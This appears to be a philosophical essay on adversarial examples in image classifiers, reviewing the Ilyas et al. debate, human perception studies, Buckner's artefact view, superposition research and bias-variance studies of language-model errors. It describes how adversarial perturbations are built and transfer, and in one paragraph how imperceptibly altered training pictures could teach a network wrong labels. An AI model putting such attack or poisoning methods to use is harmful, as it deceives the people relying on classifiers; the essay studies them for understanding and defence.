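The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper in August 2019. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the second network had been learning about the first, which had in effect chosen the labels. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it got 63.1 per cent of the test photographs right, then used it to relabel the 50,000 training photographs. He trained a new network only on the 18,768 photographs that the first had labelled incorrectly. The new network got 49.7 per cent of ordinary photographs right, although every label in its training set was wrong and nobody had altered the photographs.

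Wallace also took a network that reads handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing then read 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly. Since the clothing pictures contain no digits, the labels evidently passed on something about how the first network tells digits apart.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that information passes from one network to the next, but argued that this supports their theory. The second network often had a different design from the first, so it could not simply be copying the weights. It could only learn the first network's features, which would not have helped with new photographs unless they predicted the labels. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might have called a horse a frog because the horse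 stood on a green background. A second network could learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which would often be right in CIFAR-10.

The reply is persuasive about photographs, but one of Wallace's examples shows its limits. He scattered 32 points on a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to memorise them. He then trained a new network only on adversarial versions of the points, all with wrong labels, and it got 23 of the 32 original points right. Random labels follow no pattern, so the second network had recovered only what the first had memorised. However, Wallace tested it on the same points, and what it had recovered would not help with new ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs, and training on the altered pictures did help there.

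If networks can learn this much from ordinary mistakes, as Wallace's experiment suggests, their success after training on altered pictures does not show that the alterations are special. This does not undermine charitable interpretation, since it suggests that many ordinary errors also follow patterns that are useful elsewhere. But the evidence comes from thousands of labels taken together, and some of them may have had no good reason behind them.

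### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The standard method changes a picture step by step in whatever direction most raises the score of the wrong class. Pushing a picture of a dog towards "plane" might make it a little bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran's method raised the wrong class's score in one network while keeping ten similar networks on the right answer, which ruled out changes that they would all respond to.

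His pictures fooled the intended network 98.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the standard method's pictures (99.6 per cent). But only 0.8 per cent of them made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer, compared with 52.1 per cent for the standard method. He then repeated the experiment with moved labels. A network trained on his pictures got 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs right and gave the moved label for 75.9 per cent. It had therefore learned from the visible shapes to call cats "deer", and had found no useful pattern in the alterations.

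Nakkiran also built a problem with no invisible patterns to find. Every picture was either all black or all white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even if an opponent changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a large network until it matched 99.9 per cent of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and found that a change of 0.01 could then reverse almost any of its answers on new pictures. Stopping the training early gave a network that was hard to fool, so in this case the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

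Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had wanted to show only that some adversarial examples depend on useful features, so removing accidental faults from networks would not remove the whole problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's pictures do not fool other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, two properties their theory predicts will occur together.

Both sides can be right, so an interpreter who has only the altered picture and the wrong answer cannot tell whether the error deserves a charitable reading. Two altered pictures of cats may look identical to her and both get the answer "deer", one because it contains a pattern found on real deer and the other because of a quirk in a single network. Testing the pictures on newly trained networks would help her distinguish the two causes.

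Nakkiran noted that the original experiment had another consequence: someone could teach a network the wrong names by changing the training pictures imperceptibly, while leaving every label correct. By his calculation from the published figures, a network trained on such a version of CIFAR-10 would give the neighbouring class, for example "bird" for an ordinary cat, 43.7 per cent of the time. In its training pictures, the invisible pattern of a cat had always come with the label "bird". Its training would explain the error well, and the fault would lie with whoever tampered with the pictures.

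### Other ways of training

A feature may help a network name pictures but carry little other information about them. Li and colleagues argued that a real feature, such as a shape or an edge, should be useful under several ways of training. They tried ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond alike to different versions of one picture; masked modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to restore pictures covered with noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal responses and measured its accuracy.

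To compare the methods fairly, they divided the accuracy a network reached on the filtered pictures by the accuracy it reached on the originals:

relative usefulness = accuracy with the feature alone ÷ accuracy with the full pictures.

Li and colleagues then took the lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of training, similar to a meaningless mark that someone plants in pictures of one class to make a network respond to it.

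The comparison with a planted mark goes too far, because the patterns in the original experiment helped networks classify unaltered photographs, which a planted mark would not do. The low scores also have a less damaging explanation. The pictures made with an ordinary network mostly resemble the random photographs they started from, so a method without labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern instead of the visible scene, even if the pattern predicts the label very well.

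Their results are more damaging to the argument from shared errors. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when those networks had the same design. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave an accuracy of 60.02 per cent when another network learned from them contrastively, 18.71 per cent with labels, and 10.09 per cent with masked modelling, which is no better than guessing. So when several classifiers make the same mistake, the reason may be that they all learned from labels, rather than that each found something in the picture that any careful observer would find.

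An interpreter who wants to know what was reasonable by GoogLeNet's own lights can accept this, since GoogLeNet also learned from labels. She has less support for claiming that the network has discovered something about gibbons that people have missed.

### What people can see in the pictures

If a network responds to something real in a picture, people might notice it too, at least with a hint. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online volunteers that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a computer search had produced so that a network would label them with confidence. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labeled a bagel.

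Volunteers viewed 48 such pictures and, for each, chose between the machine's label and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time. They also picked it more often than chance when the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, which was "pretzel" for the golden blob. In another version, the researchers didn't mention a machine and asked volunteers "What is this?", with all 48 labels as options. Ninety per cent of the volunteers picked the machine's label more often than chance.

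Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which is a poor measure of how often people agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Pictures and choice | Volunteers above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement expected from guessing |
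|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pictures like television static, choose one of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
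| Objects with an altered surface, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the tasks with 48 labels, a volunteer who matched the machine on two pictures out of 48 counted as agreeing with it. About 45 per cent of volunteers who couldn't see the pictures would also count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who did those tasks matched the machine on half the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape, and tested this with new volunteers. One picture, which the network called a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. When the other options were random, people chose the network's label for pictures like this 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the options were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, which can all show such a curve, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent. The network had chosen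 "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence from 1,000 labels, including the other three.

Agreement also depended on the choice of picture. For the same ten labels, volunteers did far better than chance on the pictures other people had rated most like the object, and worse than chance on those rated least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. People did no better than chance on any of the newly made static-like pictures.

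Their last experiment bears on whether the networks' shared errors point to something people could see. It used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two of these networks picked at random would agree more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time when the other label options also resembled the picture. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they were not using whatever the networks had in common.

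Most of these pictures had visible patterns, unlike the altered panda. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They argued that this might be a limit of human eyesight and not of how people recognise objects, because a network receives the pixel values directly while a person sees the picture on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people also disagree with networks about changes they can see clearly, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

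Experiments with very brief viewing come closer to the panda case. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs and flashed them for about a fifteenth of a second. They had designed the changes to pass through a model of the human retina, which gave them a better chance of affecting people. According to Dujmović and colleagues, people became slightly more likely to call a cat a dog when the change pushed the picture towards "dog", and their accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which Elsayed co-wrote, followed up this work.

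Even a small effect on people suggests that some adversarial changes are not wholly alien to human vision. Most people in a hurry still see the cat, though, so the effect does not make the network's answer a natural human mistake. The charitable reading could still hold if people were not affected at all, because a network could be using a useful cue that human eyes cannot detect. The experiments with altered training pictures are therefore better evidence for the charitable reading than the human studies.

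### From a useful pattern to a justified answer

A feature that predicts "gibbon" across thousands of ordinary photographs gives a network a reason to answer "gibbon" when it finds that feature in a new one. Whether the answer is justified also depends on what else the picture contains. Suppose a bank clerk receives a letter with a perfect forgery of a customer's signature. Accepting the letter is reasonable if nothing else seems wrong, but not if it also gives the wrong name, address and account number.

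The altered panda is more like the second letter. In the example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the strong feature was still evidence for "panda" at almost full strength, but the hundred weak ones were all evidence against it. In ordinary photographs the two kinds of evidence usually agree, which is why each can predict the label. A network trained on few or no examples where they conflict has learned little about which to rely on.

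In the problem with two measurements, a score of −0.2 would justify about 60 per cent confidence in "gibbon" if the altered picture had come from the same source as the others and pandas and gibbons were equally common. Someone who knew that an opponent had lowered both measurements by up to 0.2 would distrust the second, because a change that small can reverse it, and would answer "panda" based on the first. The network's rule is the best one for the pictures it learned from, but the opponent chose this picture because the rule fails on it.

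A further difficulty for GoogLeNet is that nobody in these experiments tested the panda picture. Goodfellow's team made it by altering a photograph to make the label "panda" less likely, without aiming at any other animal, and GoogLeNet classified the added pattern alone as "nematode". This is a reason to doubt that the pattern was itself a sign of gibbons, although it might have become one in combination with the photograph. An interpreter could find out more by adding similar patterns to many pictures, labelling as gibbons those that GoogLeNet classifies as gibbons, and checking whether a new network trained on them recognises real gibbons.

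Even a good result would support only a modest version of the charitable claim. The networks trained on altered pictures with shifted labels classified between 43.7 and 64.4 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, with only nine or ten classes to choose from. The shapes in the training pictures contradicted the labels, which probably lowered these scores, so the patterns may predict the class better than the figures suggest. But this doesn't show that the patterns justified GoogLeNet's 99.3 per cent confidence in "gibbon", when there were 1,000 possible classes and the panda was still clearly visible.

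## The view that adversarial examples are artefacts

A pattern can help to predict something without being a property of it. When Buckner was working in Germany, cycling through one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision for 30 to 45 minutes. The cause was probably sunlight flickering through the trees. He had no visual migraines anywhere else in the country, so the shape was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though the forest itself contained no jagged shapes.

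Researchers had mostly described the patterns behind adversarial errors as either noise or real features of the data. Buckner accepts that the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues rule out noise as a general explanation, since networks learned something useful from the altered pictures. He argues that the patterns may still be artefacts, regular products of the processing, like lens flare in a photograph.

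### Patterns made by the instrument

When a train passes a platform at 30 metres a second while sounding its horn at a steady 400 hertz, someone on the platform hears about 439 hertz as it approaches and 368 as it leaves. This is called the Doppler effect, and it happens because the train's motion bunches up the sound waves in front of it and stretches them out behind. A listener who has never heard of the effect may conclude that the horn changed its note, while one who understands it can work out the train's speed from the two pitches. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast something is approaching.

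Buckner's other main example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves in a Fourier series. If the signal jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, the sum of the waves climbs past 1 before settling. For a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals, five waves give a peak of about 1.09, a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves the peak is still about 1.09, but only a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. Adding waves pushes this "Gibbs overshoot" closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump very accurately, but it is a poor guide to the signal's height there.

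A misperception is a wrong judgement about what is there, while an artefact is a pattern that people can judge rightly or wrongly. The listener on the platform hears a falling pitch because the sound that reaches her does fall in pitch, and a microphone beside her would record the same fall. She makes a mistake only if she concludes that the horn changed its note. If she had misheard a steady note as a falling one, the recording would have shown that it was steady. Buckner also counts perceptual illusions as artefacts, which makes the distinction slightly less clear, but people who know about an illusion can see it without being fooled.

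If GoogLeNet's high gibbon score for the altered panda is an artefact, the network's processing turned a slight change in brightness into a strong gibbon signal. This explanation is less charitable than saying that the network correctly detected an alien category, because "gibbon" is still a misreading of a signal the processing created. It is less dismissive than calling the error noise, because someone who understood where the signal came from might be able to use it.

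### Natural kinds and the colours birds see

People can recognise a lens flare by comparing the photograph with the scene, but they cannot check a pattern that only a network detects in this way. They need another reason to trust or dismiss it. Buckner looks for one in the replies to Goodman's puzzle about why "green" is a better category for science than "grue".

W. V. Quine replied in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that evolution shaped people's sense of which things are alike. Noticing that green things resemble one another helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust the categories that come naturally to us. Adversarial examples change a network's answer but not a person's, so the features behind them are not natural in this sense.

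This does not mean that scientists should ignore these features. Quine's argument was practical, and he expected mature sciences to gradually replace the inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories produced the best-confirmed theories. People also had little evolutionary need to be good at quantum physics or at predicting how proteins fold. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, may succeed partly by using patterns spread along the whole molecule that people cannot follow.

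He compares such patterns to colours that people cannot see. Many animals are tetrachromats, with four kinds of colour-detecting cell where most people have three. A bird's feathers may look dull to us but striking to another bird, and the success of a mating display can depend on the colours we miss. A biologist who dismissed those colours as a quirk of birds' eyes would not understand the display.

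The comparison shows that a pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. But biologists can also measure the light coming off a feather with instruments, so they don't have to rely on the bird's response. Using the comparison to defend GoogLeNet would require a similar independent check on the pattern in the panda picture.

### Sorting the features

Buckner proposes sorting a network's features in three steps. Researchers would first separate features that predict labels in new data from those that do not, as they already do routinely. They would then separate the predictive features that people can recognise from those they cannot. Finally, among the unrecognisable features, they would separate artefacts from patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. He recommends being more suspicious of the artefacts until someone explains where they come from.

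For a start on this work he turns to Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, who studied features that are weighted sums of the numbers in a picture. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖Σ.

The first term is the feature's usefulness on unaltered pictures. In the second, a is the list of weights, ε is the size of the attack, ‖a‖∗ is the most a change of size one can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖Σ is how much the sum usually varies between pictures. Goh plotted a set of simple features for telling trucks from frogs and found none that were clearly both useful and non-robust. He then built features that were both, in two ways.

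One way is to combine many weak, uncorrelated features into what he called an ensemble. The hundred weak features in the earlier panda classifier example would form one, since their sum predicts the label well until an opponent lowers each of them slightly.

The other way is to mix a good feature with a useless one, which Buckner calls a containment. Suppose the good feature has a usefulness of 0.8, which an opponent can lower by only 0.1, and the useless one has a usefulness of zero, which an opponent can lower by 3. An equal mix, before rescaling to the standard size, has a usefulness of 0.4, which an opponent can lower by 1.55. The mix is useful but easy to reverse, although all its usefulness comes from the good feature, which is robust.

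Buckner would keep ensembles, which he compares to textures, and treat containments as unwanted artefacts, since a better feature could always replace them. He mistakenly describes the combined feature in an ensemble as robust, although Goh built ensembles as examples of non-robust features. In a reply published with Goh's comment, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that containments also cannot explain their experiment, in which they trained networks on altered pictures with shifted labels. Attacking a containment changes only its useless part, so the useful part would still match the original animal. A network trained on the altered pictures would then learn the wrong name for that animal and fail on ordinary photographs, but the networks in the experiment did much better.

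Ensembles and containments are ways of making features, but they don't help a researcher determine whether a feature in a real network is an artefact. Buckner suggests using triangulation for this, a method borrowed from sociology. Sociologists have no fully reliable way to measure many of the things they study, so they investigate the same question with several methods and put more trust in answers that recur. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of network on the same data. A feature that appeared in all of them would be less likely to be an artefact of any one.

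The methods have to differ in the right respect, though. Two cameras with similar lenses will both produce flares, so a disc that appears in both photographs may not be in the sky. Buckner recognises that researchers won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. The training method is one candidate, since Li and colleagues found that non-robust features often failed to carry over between networks trained in different ways. By the triangulation test, this counts in favour of the artefact view.

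Buckner also suggests testing whether a pattern is an artefact by intervening on it and seeing what else changes. Taking migraine medicine would have removed the jagged shape without changing anything in the forest. If chemists could alter one of AlphaFold's hidden patterns and make a protein fold differently, the pattern would probably not be an artefact. The test is less helpful for photographs, because editing a picture of a panda does not change the animal, whether the edit adds an invisible pattern or a real feature such as a tail.

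Knowing how a pattern arises is the best evidence of whether it is an artefact. Early networks for generating pictures often covered them with a faint checkerboard. Researchers traced it to an interaction between the data and the stride, the distance the network moves between one patch of the picture and the next. They could then predict when the checkerboard would appear and change the method to reduce it.

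### The same pattern for two purposes

Whether something counts as an artefact may depend on what people want, which Buckner raises as a difficulty for his own view. He imagines two people applying a Fourier series to the electrical signal from a heart. The first is measuring the rhythm and may welcome the Gibbs overshoot, because it makes sudden changes in the signal stand out and helps separate the phases of each beat. The second is measuring the voltage to adjust a pacemaker and could make a serious mistake by reading the overshoot as part of the signal. If an artefact is an unwanted product of processing, the same overshoot is an artefact for the second person but not the first.

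The difficulty comes from confusing two definitions of "artefact". Under the first, an artefact is a pattern that the processing helps to create, and the second adds that nobody wants the pattern. The second definition doesn't help us decide how to interpret GoogLeNet's error, because everyone already agrees that the answer "gibbon" was unwanted.

The first definition, by contrast, covers too much. The colour something looks depends on processing in people's eyes and brains, but few would call all colours artefacts. A more useful version is based on what would happen if the processing changed and the thing observed stayed the same. A different lens moves the flare, adding more waves shifts the overshoot towards the jump, and a listener riding on the train hears no change of pitch, though the sun, the jump and the horn stay the same. An interpreter can therefore check whether a pattern in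 a network depends on how that network happens to store and combine its features.

Buckner also doubts that there is always a fact about what an adversarial picture shows, since people make such pictures only to get humans and machines to give different answers. This doubt is fair for abstract patterns produced by a computer search, but less convincing for the panda picture, which began as a photograph of a panda.

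### Features that share space

When Buckner wrote, he could say only that networks were likely to produce artefacts of some kind. Research on the internal workings of networks has since suggested in detail what such an artefact might be.

Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space these numbers define, and of the feature's strength as how far the picture lies in that direction. A list of n numbers allows at most n directions at right angles to one another. The image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from a list of 512 numbers, so some of its class directions have to overlap. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works because most features are missing from most pictures, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

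When a network reads the strength of feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

Here aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, which is zero when the directions are at right angles. The sum, called interference, is the part of the reading that comes from other features.

Suppose feature j is absent from a picture, and 200 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. In an ordinary picture, perhaps five of these are present, each with a strength of 1. They add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the network's reading of feature j, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker could raise all 200 by 0.1. Each adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together they add 200 × 0.005 = 1, the same reading as if feature j were present at full strength. If each change were randomly up or down, most would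 cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.07 in either direction. This would help explain why deliberate changes fool networks much more easily than random noise.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference of this kind is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each one is rarer, so they could control superposition by changing how often the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where they stored features in opposite pairs. Conversely, training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs made them harder to fool and reduced the number of features they stored.

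Gorton and Lewis then studied versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of various sizes. Nobody can directly count the features in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small selection of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

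Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last layer examined, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, and one altered by a strong, step-by-step attack activated 351. But a picture altered by the single-step method that Goodfellow's team used on the panda activated only 128. That method had more effect in the first layer, where it raised the average from 36 to 46. The most striking evidence from a real network therefore comes from a different kind of attack than the one used on the panda.

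Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on its robustness. Their evidence for that model relies on indirect measures and does not rule out other causes, and they cannot say how much of the vulnerability is due to superposition.

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should always reduce it, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that such training sometimes increases it. This paper also used sparse autoencoders, to estimate how many features a network effectively uses. On tasks with ten classes the number of features fell by up to 60 per cent, but on tasks with two classes it rose to as much as double. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Increases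 were more likely in larger networks and on simpler tasks.

These findings count against the simple rule that a network must store less to be robust. They count less against the claim that attacks exploit interference, because a network could store more features but arrange them in a way that is harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis had themselves found that some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

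Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the theory with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Networks trained against attacks dropped exactly those 70 at every setting he tested. This result gives the connection only limited support, because a network had little to gain by keeping the weak features. The strong features were 30 times larger, and the permitted attack was several times larger than any value a weak feature could take.

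### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

The clearest evidence about how interference works comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed a task in which each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class whose evidence adds up to the largest total. This let them recalculate the correct answer after every alteration and count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

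The change that would most efficiently move the network's answer from class j to class k can be calculated from its weights. It is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the table of weights that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. An ordinary attack program that did not use this formula found nearly the same changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity between the calculated changes and those the program found was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

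The team also varied which pieces of evidence tended to appear together in the training data. When the pieces appeared independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. When a strong pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time.

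Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that made one of these networks call a truck a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". When the narrow layer had only two numbers for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten numbers the correlation was only 0.16.

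The figure is high partly because a network with only two dimensions for ten classes can hardly change one score without changing the others. These networks also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3 per cent for networks with ten dimensions, although the team saw overlaps grow in the same way in another type of network that kept its accuracy. In transformers without a narrow layer, more strongly applying a common training technique that keeps weights small had a similar effect, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The team concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the cause in every vulnerable network.

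### Whether interference is an artefact

Interference fits Buckner's definition well. It is systematic enough for researchers to calculate, and it comes from both how a network stores its features and which features occur together in the world. It can also be informative. Classes that look alike tend to have overlapping directions, so a slight rise in the "dog" score may be a sign that the picture shows a cat. When the data don't determine how the features are arranged, interference differs between networks given the same inputs, as a flare differs between lenses.

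If interference alone produced the gibbon answer, the charitable claim would fail. Many other features would together have activated a direction that normally responds to gibbons, so "gibbon" would be a false alarm by the network's own standard as well as by ours. An interpreter could still say that the later layers responded sensibly to the signal they received. But this defends only part of the network, because the part that produced the faulty signal belongs to the network too.

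The transfer results also show a weakness in triangulation. Those attacks transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time, even though they never changed the correct answer. The networks shared an artefact because they had learned from similar data and had too little room to store it. An interpreter who saw ten networks give the same wrong answer might easily conclude that they had all detected something real.

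Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the best evidence for the alien-category view, the experiment with mislabelled training pictures. They suggest that networks can learn from the altered pictures because attacks contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". They did not test this, and it requires assuming that at least some of the features an attack nudges also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. Suppose an attack made a cat look like a deer to one network by nudging 200 features that have nothing to do with deer. Learning to call those features "deer" would not help a second network recognise photographs of real deer, which do not contain them. Networks trained on the altered pictures did recognise many ordinary photographs, so the nudged features cannot all be of this kind.

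*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports a version of this, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. It reports that a classifier trained on pictures in which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful. If this is right, an attack may add faint traces of features that people could recognise if they were stronger, and the category is less alien than it seemed. Goh's earlier test suggests otherwise, since he found no sign of robust features leaking into the pictures with shifted labels.

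The most plausible explanation is therefore that an attack can add a little real evidence for the wrong class and a lot of interference that makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The proportions may differ between pictures. The pictures that Nakkiran designed to fool a single network taught other networks nothing useful, as we would expect if they exploited an arrangement of features found only in that network. The pictures in the mislabelled-training experiment must have contained more real evidence. Nobody has measured the proportions for the panda, so calling its gibbon score an artefact is still a hypothesis.

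### Whether a theory of artefacts is possible

HLRS's blog post *The strangest error* argues that the theory Buckner wants cannot exist. Such a theory would have to predict which artefacts a network will produce without running the network. But only the trained network picks up these patterns, and there is no reason to expect another method to find exactly the same ones. Even an approximate prediction, the post argues, would require a justified general rule for deciding which patterns in past data will continue. Goodman's puzzle suggests that nobody has such a rule, since the only reasons to prefer green to grue are practical. If the puzzle has no solution, there can be no theory of artefacts.

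This objection holds a theory of artefacts to a higher standard than other theories. People explained the Doppler effect and the checkerboards without solving Goodman's puzzle, and the Gibbs overshoot follows from the mathematics of adding waves however the puzzle is solved. Applying any of these theories to a new train or a new network does assume that it will behave like earlier ones, but all of science relies on that assumption, so the objection is no stronger against a theory of artefacts than against a theory of lenses.

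Stevinson and colleagues have also done part of what the post says is impossible, by calculating the direction of an attack from a network's weights without running the attack. They needed a trained network to do this, so a defender of the objection could reply that the team did not have to do the hard part, which is predicting what a network will learn. But the team also showed that the pattern of correlations in the data could largely determine how a network arranged its features, and whether attacks would transfer. Researchers could use that kind of knowledge before training.

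The objection is stronger against Buckner's third step. Although a theory of how networks store features can identify a reading that comes from interference, it cannot guarantee that science should rely on the remaining patterns, because a pattern can be present in every photograph taken so far and absent from the next. Researchers would have to check whether the patterns hold in new photographs, as they do for patterns that people can see.

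## Testing whether a charitable explanation is true

Experiments can test a charitable explanation of an error. If a model gave a wrong answer because of a category it had learned, it should usually repeat that answer when asked the same question again, and stop giving it when researchers remove the category from its processing. Language models are convenient for both experiments. Their output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, and developers have published the weights of some models, so outsiders can change their internal processing.

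### Whether the error is systematic

Someone who suspects a kitchen scale can weigh the same one-kilogram bag of flour ten times. If the scale reads 1,050 grams every time, it has a consistent fault that may have an explanation. If the readings scatter evenly around 1,000 grams, no single reading needs one. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the scattered part variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of language models in the same way:

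error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 if a model's error is the same every time and 1 if all of the error is scatter.

The Brier score is one way to measure error on a multiple-choice question. It represents an answer as 1 for the selected option and 0 for the others, then sums the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. A correct answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores 2, because it is off by 1 at the option the model chose and by 1 at the correct option. Bias² is the score of the model's average answer, and variance is the average squared distance of its individual answers from that average.

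Suppose the correct answer is A, and in ten tries a model answers B nine times and A once. Its error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its average answer is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so bias² is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and the variance is the remaining 0.18. Its error-incoherence is 0.18 ÷ 1.8 = 0.10. A second model answers A once and B, C and D three times each. Its error is also 1.8, but its bias² is 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 and its variance is 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 0.40.

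The two models are wrong equally often, but only the one that keeps answering B gives an interpreter a particular answer to explain. There is much less to explain about the other model, though she could still ask why it picks A less often than blind guessing would.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also gave the models software to repair and asked them about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

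Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer half had similar accuracy but much higher error-incoherence, which the question's difficulty can't explain. But a model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong, in which case the longer reasoning is a result of the problem, not its cause. One result suggests this, because error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers allowed models to reason for longer.

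The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. They also trained small networks of up to five million weights to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

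All these figures depend on which answers people have marked as correct, since bias is the distance from those answers. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the marked answers contain no mistakes. If a marked answer were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would appear to have a large bias and no variance on that question, as would a model with a persistent misconception.

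### A flaw in the measure

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem in the version of error-incoherence behind the main results on model size. That version uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, and it combines a model's answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Each answer gives one option a probability of almost 1 and each of the others one in a trillion, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

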